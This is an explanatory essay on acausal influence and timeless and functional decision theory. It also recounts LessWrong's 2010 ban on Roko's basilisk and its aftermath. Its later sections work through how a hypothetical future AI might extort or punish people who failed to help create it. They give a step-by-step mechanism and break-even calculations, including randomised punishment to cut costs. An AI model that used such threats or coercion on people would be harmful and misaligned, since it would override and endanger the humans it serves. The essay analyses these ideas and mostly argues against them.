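# Should Acausal Influence and Timeless Decision Theory Be Discussed Openly or Left to a Few Researchers?

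## What are acausal influence and timeless decision theory, and what is the dispute?

Decision theory is the study of how an agent ought to choose, given what it believes and wants. On the usual view, the agent should choose the act that would cause the best results. Some researchers think this leaves something out. Two agents who reason in the same way will tend to reach the same decision even if no signal passes between them, and an agent with a good enough model of another can respond to the other's choice before it is made. Acausal influence is a dependence of this kind, between an agent's choice and something the choice does not physically cause. If agents ought to take such dependences into account, then agents who will never meet could have reason to do each other favours or to threaten each other.

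Most of the public argument about this idea goes back to LessWrong, a community blog about rationality and artificial intelligence that Eliezer Yudkowsky founded. In 2010 he deleted a post about how a future superintelligence might threaten people living now, and banned the topic. Readers and critics have disagreed ever since about whether such ideas can hurt the people who think about them, whether they are worth anyone's time, and whether they should be left to a few specialists. All sides rely on a piece of decision theory that is easiest to explain with a small game.

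### The prisoner's dilemma against a copy

Two players each choose, without talking, whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets $10 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets $15 and the other gets nothing. They play once, so nobody can retaliate later. The payoffs come from LessWrong's reference article on Roko's basilisk, the argument in the deleted post.

Causal decision theory (CDT) is the rule that one should choose the act with the best physical effects. If the other player cooperates, defecting pays $15 and cooperating pays $10. If the other player defects, defecting pays $1 and cooperating pays nothing. Defecting is better in both cases (it "dominates" cooperating), so a player who follows CDT defects.

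If the other player is an exact copy, with the same mind and the same information, both will make the same move and get either $10 each or $1 each. A follower of CDT still defects and gets $1. The player may be certain that the moves will match, but uses that knowledge only to predict the result, not to compare the options. Because the player's move does not cause the copy's move, the player holds the copy's move fixed when comparing options, and defecting earns more whichever move the copy makes.

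Exact copies are an extreme case. Suppose instead that the other player's choice matches one's own with probability q, whichever choice one makes. Then the expected payoffs are:

- cooperate: 10 × q + 0 × (1 − q) = 10q
- defect: 1 × q + 15 × (1 − q) = 15 − 14q

Cooperating has the higher expected payoff when 10q > 15 − 14q, or when q exceeds 15/24 (0.625). At q = 0.5, where one's own choice carries no information about the other's, defecting yields an expected $8 and cooperating $5. At q = 0.9, cooperating yields $9 and defecting $2.40. The case for cooperating therefore requires only somebody who matches one's choice about two times in three, not a clone. Raising the prize for lone defection from $15 to $30 raises the threshold to roughly 0.77.

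This is the calculation of evidential decision theory (EDT), whose followers pick the act that they would be most pleased to learn they had chosen. It treats one's own choice as evidence about the other player's. The standard complaint is that evidence of this sort can be worthless as a guide to action. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, go through the classic example, in which a lesion makes people enjoy smoking and, separately, gives them cancer, while smoking itself does no harm. Choosing to smoke is then bad news about whether one has the lesion. Abstaining does nothing to remove it. A simple follower of EDT abstains all the same and gives up a pleasure for nothing. (EDT has defenders who dispute this, and Yudkowsky and Soares themselves call the example badly confused and rest their case on others.)

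Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory (TDT) also leads to cooperation with the copy, but for a different reason. If two working calculators on opposite sides of the world both add 6288 and 1048, neither affects the other, but it makes no sense to imagine one showing 7336 and the other showing something else. A follower of TDT regards the two players as two such calculators, both running the same reasoning, and asks what that reasoning should conclude. Each player gets $10 if it concludes "cooperate" and $1 if it concludes "defect", so it concludes "cooperate".

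The two routes reach the same conclusion with a copy, but they differ in more than wording, because for TDT it also matters why the choices match, not just how often, which is all that q measures. The dependence counts if both players run the same procedure or one has modelled the other's, but not if the choices match through some shared background that works like the lesion. LessWrong's contributors say that TDT gives mutual cooperation provided that both players run TDT and this is common knowledge between them, which is a much stronger condition than a match rate of 63%.

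### Newcomb's problem, TDT and UDT

The physicist William Newcomb devised the puzzle that divided the field, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent faces two boxes. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has put the million in the opaque box only if she predicted that the agent would take that box alone. She has already made her prediction and left. Should the agent take both boxes or just the opaque one?

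A follower of CDT takes both boxes, because the money is either there or it isn't, and either way taking both yields $1,000 more than taking only the opaque box. But people who reason like this nearly always find the opaque box empty. Taking one box is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000 on average, and taking both is worth 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. Causal theorists accept that one-boxers get rich, but answer that the predictor has chosen to reward irrational people and that rational people are just unlucky. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the predictor rewards the choice regardless of how the agent arrived at it, so anyone can get the million by being the sort of agent who predictably takes one box.

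*Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky, 2010) distinguishes this puzzle from the lesion by whether a follower of CDT would choose to bind himself in advance. Before the prediction, he would accept a chance to bind himself to taking one box, since the binding would cause the predictor to fill the box. He would refuse a chance to bind himself never to smoke (Yudkowsky's version has chewing gum and throat abscesses), since it would do nothing for his health. So the two problems differ even by the causal theorist's own standard. Binding oneself in advance to a response is called precommitment, and it recurs in the later argument about threats. TDT is in effect a rule for acting as though one had already made the useful precommitments.

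Under TDT, an agent should choose as if fixing the output of its decision procedure wherever anyone runs or predicts that procedure. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor's model of the agent is one of those places, so an agent who imagines taking both boxes must also imagine that the predictor foresaw this and left the opaque box empty. No signal travels back in time, and TDT does not require believing that one does. LessWrong's entry on the theory traces it to the view that rationality should be about "winning", meaning getting what one wants, and in Newcomb's problem followers of CDT get $1,000 while others get a million.

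Yudkowsky mentioned TDT on LessWrong well before he explained it. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai (2009) said he was writing because there seemed little hope of Yudkowsky publishing soon. Dai put together an alternative from the forum's discussions and his own ideas. Yudkowsky (2009) then posted *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, a list of starting points from which a reader with enough background could rebuild TDT, and said that a proper account would take a small book. The 2010 paper is about that long, but it still leaves the formal statement of the algorithm for later.

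Under Wei Dai's theory, which became known as updateless decision theory (UDT), an agent should follow the policy that looked best before it made any observations. In one of his examples, a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. On tails, it pays $10,000 to an agent if it predicts that the agent would have handed over $100 on heads. On heads, it asks for the $100. An agent who sees heads and reasons from there has nothing to gain by paying. But before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of $4,950 (half of $10,000 minus half of $100), while a policy of refusing has an expected value of zero, so an agent following UDT pays. The agent relies on a "mathematical intuition subroutine" to estimate the logical consequences of its choices, and Dai acknowledged that he knew of no general way to build one. He also named as an open problem how to translate preferences about the physical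 world into the form the theory requires.

Yudkowsky and Soares's functional decision theory (FDT) is the most careful statement of the same family of ideas, and they concede that it has a related gap. To weigh an option it will not take, an FDT agent has to imagine its own procedure giving an output that the procedure logically cannot give, which is like imagining that 6288 and 1048 add up to something other than 7336. Nobody has a satisfactory account of how to reason about such cases. Yudkowsky and Soares call this the main drawback of FDT compared with CDT, though they regard it as a technical difficulty. While the theory is incomplete, it is hard to show either that some exotic threat would work or that none could.

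Academic decision theorists mostly argue about CDT and EDT. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (Topper, 2020), which argues for FDT, describes CDT as the current standard in decision theory and computer science and FDT as fairly new. The main papers on TDT and FDT came from Yudkowsky's own research institute. But Yudkowsky and Soares list related work by others, including the philosophers David Gauthier, Wolfgang Spohn and Christopher Meacham, and many people outside LessWrong have been unhappy with the conclusion that rational players must defect against each other. Yudkowsky writes that no experiment could falsify EDT, CDT or TDT, because they disagree only about what would have followed from choices that nobody made.

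### Trade and threats without contact

In acausal trade, agents who cannot communicate benefit each other by each acting on a prediction of what the other wants and will do. LessWrong's *Acausal Trade* traces the idea to Douglas Hofstadter's concept of superrationality, which he illustrated with a game for twenty players who cannot talk to each other. Each may ask for a billion dollars, and a player gets it only if nobody else asks. Players who reason alike get nothing if they all ask or all hold back. Their best strategy is for each to ask with a probability of one in twenty, which gives about a 38% chance that exactly one asks.

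Hofstadter's players are all in the same position, but acausal traders need not be, and they may want quite different things. Suppose one agent mostly values time and another mostly values space, and each might find itself in a world rich in the resource it has little use for. Each could then use that resource for the other's goals, expecting the other to do the same in the opposite position. If an agent in such a world can secure either 1 unit of value for itself or 10 for its counterpart, giving up the 1 is worthwhile only if there is more than a one in ten chance that a counterpart exists, is in the mirror situation, and helps because agents like this one help. The last condition is the hardest to meet. If the counterpart would have helped anyway, the agent could keep its 1 unit and still receive the 10.

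The usual objection to acausal trade is that either party could cheat, since nobody can check and there is no reputation to lose. Those who believe in such trades answer that a capable partner would predict the cheating and so never make its side of the exchange. The trade therefore depends entirely on prediction. LessWrong's contributors allow that an agent with complicated goals might not be able to conclude that any particular trading partner has a meaningful chance of existing. They suggest that it could spread its favours over many possible partners according to their probability. They expect this calculation to be worthwhile "in the limiting case of increasing super-intelligence", which humans are some way from reaching.

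A puzzle about promises leads to the question of threats. In this puzzle, which Yudkowsky and Soares take from the philosopher Derek Parfit, an agent is dying in the desert. A driver will take her to the city if she agrees to pay $1,000 on arrival. The driver can't enforce the deal but can detect a lie 99% of the time. A follower of causal decision theory would see no benefit in paying once she reached the city. She knows this in advance, so she can't honestly promise to pay, and the driver leaves her to die. A follower of functional decision theory would pay, and the driver can tell, so she lives. She gains nothing more by paying once she is in the city, but she pays because being an agent who pays is what got her out of the desert.

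A threat has the same structure, with a punishment in place of the payment. Carrying out a threat after the victim has already refused is normally a waste, so a target who can foresee that a follower of CDT won't do it has no reason to worry. But an agent that can keep a promise because of what others predicted about it, even when doing so no longer benefits it, may be able to carry out a threat for the same reason. LessWrong contributors make the same point about precommitment in general, that new opportunities for contracts bring new opportunities for blackmail. Acausal blackmail, also called acausal extortion, is a threat that works only because its target predicts it, with no message sent.

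This argument shows only what the threatener may be able to do. It leaves open whether any target would have reason to give in (Yudkowsky and Soares claim that FDT agents resist extortion). Still, it explains why some people came to see reading about these ideas as a risk. A party to a trade wants to be understood, since the other side has to predict it correctly, whereas the target of a threat would rather nobody expected it to respond. If the threat works only through the target's own prediction, the target might do best never to have thought about the threatener.

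An idea with that property would be an information hazard, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a risk of harm from true information being spread or known. Ordinary examples include the specifications of a dangerous technology and, for a single person, information that triggers an anxiety disorder. If the argument for acausal blackmail is mistaken, it isn't an information hazard in Bostrom's sense, although it may still distress someone who believes it. Participants in the dispute often use the term for both kinds of harm.

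### What people disagree about

Yudkowsky came to decision theory through his work on AI. Edge's *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky* gives 2001 as the year he co-founded the organisation now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In 2010 it was called the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), and its central concern was Friendly AI (FAI), the older term for a superintelligent AI that reliably promotes good ends. Such a system might rewrite its own code, and Yudkowsky wanted a decision theory that would stay stable while it did so. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) also presents decision theory as necessary for aligning smarter-than-human systems with human interests. Yudkowsky, who moderated the forum, had also invented one of the theories in question and thought a great deal might depend on getting such theories right.

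People tend to confuse three disagreements. The first is about danger, and it includes both a question for decision theory, whether a distant agent could exploit someone's thoughts, and an empirical question, whether people have suffered from believing that one could. The second is about productivity, since acausal trade could be safe to discuss and still be a poor use of nearly everyone's time. The third is about whether the author, the reader, the forum's owner or some body of experts should decide what gets said. Answering one of these questions doesn't settle the others. Someone who thinks the subject is harmless and useless has no particular reason to ban it, since people enjoy many subjects of that kind. The best case for leaving it to specialists depends on its being both hazardous and important.

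There are roughly four possible policies. To compare them, suppose a researcher finds what looks like a sound argument that agents using some decision theory would give in to acausal blackmail.

If the rule is silence by everyone, she tells nobody and stops working on it. Yudkowsky has proposed something close to this as a professional standard. In a 2014 Reddit thread that LessWrong's article reproduces, he wrote that people with expert knowledge of information hazards should never discuss them, even to explain why a given proposal fails, in case somebody finds a way to repair it. In his comment on the 2010 post, he took a similar position on the possible benefits, writing that any acausal trade worth doing should be left to an FAI. That would postpone such trade and require nothing of human researchers in the meantime.

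Under the restricted option, she shares the argument only with a small group of trusted researchers, who study it in private. Unlike silence, this lets people work on the problem, but someone has to pick the group, and outsiders have to take its conclusions on trust.

Under open discussion with precautions, she would publish but leave out details whose only use is to frighten. She might use a plain title and a warning so that readers can decide for themselves whether to go on.

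Under ordinary open discussion, she posts it like any other result in decision theory and waits for someone to find the mistake. This is close to current practice on LessWrong, where the page on acausal trade lists dozens of posts from 2011 to 2025. Posting openly can also be a deliberate way of handling a hazard. Bostrom's paper on information hazards, as quoted on LessWrong, advises that "in many cases, the best response is no response", meaning that people should carry on as though the hazard did not exist.

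Some parts of the subject can be discussed openly while others are restricted. Yudkowsky took this approach in 2010. His institute published the long paper on TDT, including its argument for cooperation between players who cannot communicate, but he barred LessWrong's users from discussing the blackmail that Roko had tried to derive from TDT.

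## What happened when LessWrong banned the subject in 2010?

On 23 July 2010, a LessWrong user called Roko published a post titled "Solutions to the Altruist's burden: the Quantum Billionaire Trick". People remember its argument against coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), Yudkowsky's proposal for what a Friendly AI should aim at. Under CEV, the AI would work out what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought for longer, and act on whatever those wishes had in common. Yudkowsky wanted an AI that could pursue human goals while leaving room for moral progress, which a fixed list of human values would not allow.

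Roko worried that such an AI might punish people for not having helped to create it. A benevolent superintelligence could prevent a great deal of suffering, so by its own values it should exist as early as possible. Donations to work on existential risk (the risk of human extinction or some equally permanent disaster) would make its arrival more likely. Once the AI exists, it can't change what anyone donated. But if people in 2010 could foresee that it would punish those who held back, they might give more, and an AI that took acausal influence into account might therefore punish those who didn't. The threat would cover everybody who knew about existential risk and gave less than all of their disposable income. It would be greatest for people who had thought about the argument, since they were the most likely to model the AI well enough for the threat to influence them. Roko granted that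 this would be unjust, but thought a utilitarian would commit this sort of injustice. Other commenters mostly rejected the argument, reasoning that an AI that already exists gains nothing by punishing people for the past.

Roko concluded that nobody should build an AI of this kind. Rob Bensinger's *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk* (2015) recounts an exchange from the original thread in which one commenter objected that threats of torture would bring a mob to SIAI's gates, not more donations. Roko answered that he was on the side of the mob, and that SIAI should replace CEV with a goal that ruled out "negative incentives" for people working on existential risk. He argued that an AI built on CEV would torture people, that this was intolerable, and that CEV should therefore be abandoned. Later readers kept the claim about torture but reversed his conclusion, and took him to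 be telling people to donate.

It is less clear why Roko chose to make this point in a public post. By his own reasoning, someone who never hears of the threat is safe from it. Bensinger, arguing with critics in the comments under his article, found it hard to see how Roko could have believed the argument and still published it. One critic replied that somebody else would have had the same idea eventually. LessWrong was then the main place where people discussed the safety of AI designs, the critic said, so an early public warning there left the most time to abandon a bad one. That is a fair defence of warning people about CEV but, as Bensinger pointed out, someone worried that a utilitarian AI would do terrible things for the greater good could use much simpler examples that don't put the reader under threat.

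### The deletion

Yudkowsky replied in the comments, angrily and partly in capital letters. He called Roko an idiot and told him that thinking in enough detail about superintelligences that might blackmail you is the only thing that gives them a motive to go through with it. He thought the right policy was obviously to take part in acausal trades that benefit both sides and ignore all acausal blackmail. But nobody had yet proved formally that TDT would support this policy, and he thought people should not think about distant blackmailers in detail until somebody did. He added that a Friendly AI would probably cancel out the effects of any real blackmail, so that no superintelligence would have a reason to try it.

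Yudkowsky gave two reasons for the ban. The first was that the post could give people nightmares. Roko had written that one person at SIAI, whom he did not name, was already having terrible nightmares. The second was that the post could give distant superintelligences a motive to carry out threats against readers who thought about them in sufficient detail. Yudkowsky immediately added that he doubted anyone foolish enough to do this would know the sufficient detail, and that he wasn't sure he knew it himself.

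He then deleted the post and the discussion beneath it, and barred the topic from the site. He does not seem to have banned Roko, who removed his own contributions soon afterwards. The idea got its name from a comparison to a basilisk, made before he deleted the post. *Roko's basilisk*, an article on RationalWiki, a wiki that aims to debunk pseudoscience and crank beliefs, reports that the user jimrandomh made the comparison in a comment on the original post. The modern basilisk, an image that kills whoever looks at it, comes from David Langford's 1988 story "BLIT".

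Readers who had missed the post now had to judge it by its deletion. One was willing to take Yudkowsky's word that it was dangerous, because he knew far more about AI. A reader who had seen the post agreed, and distinguished two dangers, one unlikely but extremely bad and the other milder but, according to evidence in the post, already causing some harm. Others were furious. One asked what would stop people who deleted thought experiments from killing a million people if their probability estimates justified it, and claimed to have a backup of everything Roko had written and of the comments Yudkowsky had deleted. Another user warned that the thread was bound to make readers curious and that they should stop reading, then repeated the warning in a simple letter-substitution cipher.

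Yudkowsky went on deleting comments that gave away details of the topic, and the people who had written them did not always find out. One user had discussed Roko's post in a long comment and had asked, in the comment itself, for a chance to edit it if it went too far. Nobody replied, and the user eventually checked and found that the whole comment had gone. This came out in December 2010, in the comments on *Best career models for doing research?*

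### The December dispute

Kaj Sotala had started that thread to ask whether somebody who wanted to do useful research should get a university post or take a part-time job and work independently. Roko, who had returned to the site, said in the comments that he regretted the five years he had spent on these subjects, including time at SIAI and in Oxford. He also claimed that a senior member of SIAI had once criticised him for not being prepared to undergo torture for the cause. Soon much of the thread was about SIAI and the deleted post.

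Roko no longer wanted the post back. He wrote that people who held the censored idea were keeping it to themselves because they correctly judged that releasing it would do more harm than good. Yudkowsky wrote that "the attempt to censor was botched and I regret the botchery". He said that instead of commenting or explaining anything, he should have sent Roko a private message asking him to take the post down, without giving a reason. Roko answered that he would have taken it down, and that he was at fault for not asking before he posted it. By the end of 2010, the two agreed that the post should have been removed and that a private message would have been enough.

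David Gerard, a user who had read the idea and thought it silly, had been telling Yudkowsky's defenders that anybody who had spent a few years on the internet could have predicted what a public deletion would do. He also argued that if TDT had led Yudkowsky to the decision, the theory had failed in a real case and people should trust it less in the next one. Another user replied that TDT had helped only to establish that thinking about the topic might be dangerous, and that Yudkowsky had used ordinary judgement, in a hurry, to decide what to do about it. This seems right, since nothing in TDT implies that he should have shouted at the poster before deleting the post.

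A further comment in the exchange was that people who think it right to suppress a topic will usually also think it wrong to argue about it in public. Public arguments about a ban, including all these threads, are therefore likely to leave out some of the case for it.

On 10 December a user called waitingforgodel took the protest much further in a post called *How To Lose 100 Karma In 6 Hours*. Seven weeks earlier he had precommitted to raising existential risk by 0.0001% whenever LessWrong censored a post or comment. Yudkowsky had now deleted something, and waitingforgodel estimated that he had carried out the threat twenty minutes later. His method was to email, and perhaps phone, American conservatives and urge them to support a law that he thought would make an unfriendly AI more likely to arrive before a friendly one. He denied that this was blackmail and compared it to a fine for driving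 without a seat belt, since he was setting a rule for Yudkowsky just as Yudkowsky had set rules for him.

Readers calculated that one millionth of the world's population was about 6,790 people, so if waitingforgodel's estimate was right, he had killed that many on average over a deleted comment, without counting future generations. Another user doubted that an email could have such an effect. The post's score fell to −75. According to waitingforgodel, Yudkowsky held that the only correct answer was to ignore the threat, as he had also prescribed for threats from superintelligences.

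Carl Shulman gave the most informative judgement in the thread. The *Timeline of Carl Shulman publications* lists papers on advanced AI from 2009 and one for SIAI in 2010. Shulman had shared rooms with Roko in Oxford while visiting the Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's research centre, and said that Roko's post drew on garbled versions of his work there. He also thought the story about torture came from him, in a philosophical conversation where he had been arguing against extreme self-sacrifice. Asked about the deletion, he said that Yudkowsky had meant well and had knowingly accepted bad publicity for SIAI. He thought that learning the idea had negative expected value for the overwhelming majority of people, though he called this estimate unstable.

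He still called the deletion a clear mistake, because the alarm it caused had led more people to read and think about the idea. He considered the continuing deletions mostly futile. He also offered to bet $500 against $50 that LessWrong would not ban another topic in the next twenty months, a bet that makes sense only if he was at least 91% confident. When he added that Yudkowsky also recognised the mistake, another user corrected him, saying that Yudkowsky thought the public deletion was worse than a quiet one but still better than leaving the post up.

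### RationalWiki, Slate and xkcd

A few months after the deletion, an anonymous editor added a passage about it to RationalWiki's article on LessWrong. The editor wrote that LessWrong's leaders sincerely believed they were protecting readers from an idea so horrible that just knowing it made it more likely to come true. The editor had inferred this belief from Yudkowsky's comments. The passage eventually became a separate article. Because LessWrong's users could not discuss the topic on their own site, RationalWiki remained the main source on it for several years.

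RationalWiki's editors had trouble following Roko's reasoning and thought he was promoting Yudkowsky's programme. They presented the basilisk as a futurist version of Pascal's wager, used to persuade people to adopt certain beliefs about AI or even to donate money. Bensinger complains that nobody ever gave an example of someone using it that way. He suspects that other outlets copied the claim from RationalWiki and so made it look better supported than it was. *Business Insider*, for instance, concluded that you had better help the robots. The error mattered because it made a bad philosophical argument on a blog look like an attempt at extortion.

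In July 2014 David Auerbach wrote about the basilisk in *Slate*, under the headline "The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All Time". He described LessWrong's users as "freaked out" by it and said that at least some of them accepted the premises that made it dangerous, though he did not say how many. Gwern, a long-standing user, reported that only a few took it very seriously. No survey settles the matter, and the ban was the main evidence outsiders had of a general panic.

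A few months later the webcomic xkcd published a strip about the AI-box experiment, a role-playing exercise in which one person plays an AI and tries to talk another into releasing it. The strip's hidden caption mentioned the basilisk. In the LessWrong thread *xkcd on the AI box experiment*, one user proposed selling plush basilisks to raise money for MIRI. Another suggested a page explaining what LessWrong's members actually thought, because RationalWiki's article was at the top of Google's results.

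Yudkowsky responded on Reddit with a long comment attacking RationalWiki, which the strip had not mentioned. Reddit moderators removed the comment under a rule against inflammatory posts and later restored an edited version. In the LessWrong thread, a member of the site's Facebook group complained that Yudkowsky had expelled several people without warning after they took part in discussions of the *Slate* article. Yudkowsky answered that he had been removing everyone who made stupid comments, not only people who mocked the basilisk. A user called V_V thought Yudkowsky had no standing to complain that people were learning about the basilisk from RationalWiki, because he had prevented them for years from learning about it on LessWrong.

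That thread ran to 234 comments, some of them by Yudkowsky, so he was evidently no longer enforcing the ban strictly by the end of 2014. In October 2015, Bensinger publicly announced that the ban "isn't in effect anymore" and pointed readers to a new reference page on the subject. Moderators could still delete particularly poor discussions. Bensinger did not say when the ban had ended, so it formally lasted at most a little over five years.

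### Yudkowsky's explanations

In his fullest account, also on Reddit in 2014, Yudkowsky said that he had "very foolishly" yelled at Roko. He had been shocked that somebody who believed he had found an idea that would get people tortured had promptly put it on the public internet. It had never occurred to him that Roko might be right about CEV, and he had failed to say so because he thought it was obvious. What worried him was the large class of similar ideas near to Roko's. Some unknown variant might escape the objections, and none of them offered any benefit to the people who heard about them. With nothing to be gained, he thought, it didn't matter how improbable the danger was. (Whether that is a good rule for handling such ideas is a question about precaution, and one can reject it while believing his account of his motives.)

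Several people have objected that this is not what Yudkowsky said in 2010. One critic, replying to Bensinger, quoted the passages in capitals and concluded that Yudkowsky had been scared and had thought Roko's argument was at least close to one that would work. Another user complained that the reasons for the ban kept changing, first to stop superintelligences from blackmailing people and then to protect readers from distress.

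Yudkowsky answered, in a reply quoted by RationalWiki, that a Friendly AI torturing people who had not helped it exist has "probability ~0, nor did I ever say otherwise". The 2010 comment supports him on that narrow point. In it, the blackmailers are distant superintelligences in general, and the Friendly AI's role is to handle any worthwhile acausal trade and counteract blackmail. Bensinger adds that Yudkowsky could have been worried about nightmares, afraid of an unknown variant and angry with Roko all at once. Distress was one of the two reasons Yudkowsky gave at the time.

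In 2010 Yudkowsky wrote that Roko had done something that potentially gave superintelligences an increased motive to do evil, but in 2014 he said that the problem had not been the post itself. The word "potentially", and his doubt that anyone knew the sufficient detail, are consistent with the later account, but a reader in 2010 could not have known that he was thinking of hypothetical variants and considered the posted version plainly wrong. The critics seem right that he took the general danger seriously, which he has never denied, but they go too far when they conclude that he believed Roko.

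Yudkowsky's handling of the matter made little sense even by his own account. Bensinger argues that if Yudkowsky thought somebody might repair the argument, he should not have used it to teach a lesson in a public thread. If he didn't think so, or stopped thinking so after some analysis, then banning the subject for years was a poor way to teach people to be careful with real hazards. Yudkowsky later called removing the post "a huge mistake".

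### Did the ban spread the idea?

Nobody has figures for how many people read Roko's post before the deletion or how many would have read it later. Shulman's judgement in December 2010 was an estimate, though he is a good witness because he had ties to SIAI and thought the idea better left unread. Threads from that month also show how the ban affected users. Some who had never seen the post discussed whether to look for it, and some looked. One said he had not taken the idea seriously when Roko posted it, but became badly distressed when he later learned of the censorship and concluded that the idea must have some merit. Waitingforgodel announced a website that would republish whatever LessWrong deleted.

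This is the Streisand effect, in which an attempt to hide something draws attention to it. In the 2014 thread, the user Punoxysm blamed Yudkowsky's reaction for the basilisk's wider audience and said he should have expected this. Journalists and wiki editors were mostly writing about the ban, though a story about a vengeful future AI might have spread anyway. Without the ban, they would have had an obscure post that its first readers had rejected, on a site where anyone with a few points could publish.

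The episode doesn't show that deletion always backfires. As one user pointed out under Bensinger's article, nobody hears about the cases in which censorship works. The same user described a Reddit forum on technology where a program had removed every post about Tesla for over a year before anyone noticed. Yudkowsky's deletion was unusually easy to notice, because people had already read the post and he gave them an alarming explanation for removing it. A private request to Roko in July 2010 might well have kept the idea obscure, since Roko said he would have complied. By December there were backups, and the later deletions mainly gave people something new to argue about.

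## Can thinking about an acausal threat expose a person to it?

Yudkowsky warned in 2010 that thinking in detail about a superintelligent blackmailer gives it a motive to follow through. This is a claim about decision theory, and it could be true even though he handled Roko's post badly. Most LessWrong users who have written about it think the threat doesn't work on humans, but they give quite different reasons, some much better than others.

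### How the threat would work

*The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (Ellsberg 1968) analyses ordinary threats as a game in which the victim can resist or comply, and the threatener can accept the result or punish. Carrying out a threat usually leaves the threatener worse off, so threats are somewhat implausible from the start, and the threatener has to make his plausible enough, as a kidnapper might by writing letters or building up a reputation. An acausal threatener can't send anything, so the target has to convince herself by working out what the threatener would do.

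Suppose the target is a person alive now, and the threatener is an AI that somebody might build later. The mechanism has four steps, and each needs several things to be true:

1. The target models the AI. The AI must have a fair chance of existing, and she must know enough about it for her model to match its actual decision.
2. She learns from her model that the AI would punish her for defying it. She must be able to tell an AI that would really do this from one that would only like her to think so.
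3. She complies. She must know what the AI wants, be able to provide it, and be the sort of person who gives in.
4. The AI therefore has a reason to be the kind of agent that punishes. It must follow a decision theory in which this sort of dependence counts, be able to work out how she would have reasoned, and gain more from compliance than it spends on punishment.

It takes all four steps to give the AI a motive, and thinking about the threat gets a person no further than the first. Thinking about it looks like a way of exposing oneself because someone who has never thought about the AI is ruled out at that step.

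The mechanism is clearest with two computer programs, Alice and Bob. Alice runs first and can read the source code of Bob, which will certainly run later. Bob's code produces things Alice likes if she has left Bob a large sum of money, and things she dislikes otherwise. Alice reads this and pays, so Bob profits from a threat that nobody sent. If Bob followed causal decision theory (CDT), Alice would see that in the code and keep her money. Most objections to Roko's argument are based on the many differences between a person imagining a future AI and Alice reading Bob's code.

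The mechanism is also somewhat circular. The AI punishes only if people like the target would give in, and she gives in only if the AI would punish. This is consistent with either of two outcomes, one in which she would give in and the AI threatens her, and one in which she would refuse and it doesn't. The four steps don't show which would happen.

### What the threatener gains

Suppose compliance is worth 100 to the threatener and punishing costs it 10. The target complies with probability p if there is a threat and never otherwise. A threatener that always follows through can expect

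100p − 10(1 − p) = 110p − 10,

which is positive only if p is greater than 1/11, or about 9%. The table compares this with the return from a bluff, assuming that the target can't tell the difference and that the bluffer never punishes anyone.

| Chance that the target complies | Return from a real threat | Return from a bluff |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | −10 | 0 |
| 5% | −4.5 | 5 |
| 10% | 1 | 10 |
| 50% | 45 | 50 |
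| 90% | 89 | 90 |

An AI only loses by threatening someone who always refuses. If some people would have helped it anyway, a larger share must comply for the threat to break even, because the AI gains nothing by threatening those people. If 20% would help without a threat, more than about 27% must comply under one for the AI to come out ahead.

The 9% figure depends on how much an AI is assumed to lose by punishing someone, and a superintelligence might lose very little. The LessWrong user Horosphere, who defended the threat in an April 2026 post called *Roko's Basilisk may work on humans*, suggests that an AI could save resources by punishing people in only a few randomly chosen possible worlds. If it punished one refusal in a hundred, and people were just as afraid of that, it would break even at a compliance rate of about 0.1%. So it isn't safe to assume that torturing people would take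 too many resources to be worthwhile. The AI might also lose more than the 9% figure assumes, because other powerful agents might dislike torturers and retaliate. An expected loss of 15 from retaliation for each punishment would raise the original threshold from 9% to 20%.

The comparison with bluffing is a stronger argument against the threat. When targets can't tell a real threat from a bluff, following through gains nothing, whatever the value of p, because a bluffer gets the same compliance without spending resources on punishment. Punishing makes sense only if it wins some compliance that a bluff would not. With the original numbers, if half of all targets would give in to a real punisher, punishing is worthwhile only if fewer than 45% would give in to a bluffer. If only 10% would give in to a real punisher, fewer than 1% can be willing to give in to a bluffer, so targets would have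 to tell the two apart almost perfectly.

### Why a human is a poor target

The most common objection in 2010 was that punishing people for the past can't change it. This objection is decisive if the AI follows CDT. But anyone who rejects CDT needs a further argument, because the same reasoning implies that the traveller in Parfit's hitchhiker problem shouldn't pay the driver who has already rescued her. Yudkowsky conceded in 2014 that most arguments against the view that rational players defect in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma are also, implicitly, arguments against this objection.

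A LessWrong commenter argued that an AI that starts out following CDT would have reason to turn itself into an agent that honours acausal deals, but only deals that begin after the change. On this argument, it would have no reason to carry out threats over what people did before it existed, because their actions would already be settled when it chose how to rebuild itself. Horosphere replied that an AI's policy can acausally influence the number of possible worlds in which it comes to exist, so an AI might rebuild itself with that in mind. But only an AI that already cared about acausal influence would count that as a benefit, so the reply doesn't refute the commenter's point about CDT agents.

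Yudkowsky's own main objection was that nobody on Earth, including him, knew enough to get themselves blackmailed in this way, even if they were trying. A blackmailer would much prefer to be believed and then not punish anyone, just as a player in the prisoner's dilemma would like to be trusted and then defect. The victim needs very strong knowledge of the blackmailer to rule this out. Raemon, a LessWrong moderator, makes the same point for the site's newer users in *Worrying less about acausal extortion* (2023). Raemon guesses that it would take at least a planet-sized brain to simulate an AI well enough to make a specific conditional deal with it, and adds that "a human vaguely imagining a hypothetical future AI does not count".

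A commenter under Raemon's post questioned why the AI would need so much knowledge. If torture made people even slightly more likely to cooperate, and their cooperation made the AI more likely to exist, the AI might still think it worthwhile. This is partly right, since a small difference in compliance is enough if punishment takes few enough resources. But people's compliance has to depend on what the AI would really do. People get their ideas about vengeful AIs from blog posts and from each other, so they would have the same ideas and fears even if no future AI would actually punish anyone.

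Horosphere's answer to this is the best argument in the 2026 post. Nearly all of a superintelligence's mind has no bearing on whether it would punish anyone. The part that matters could be a short piece of reasoning that a human can follow, in which case the human and the AI are like Yudkowsky's two calculators working out the same sum. If the AI could find a flaw in the reasoning and reject it, the human was wrong to find it convincing.

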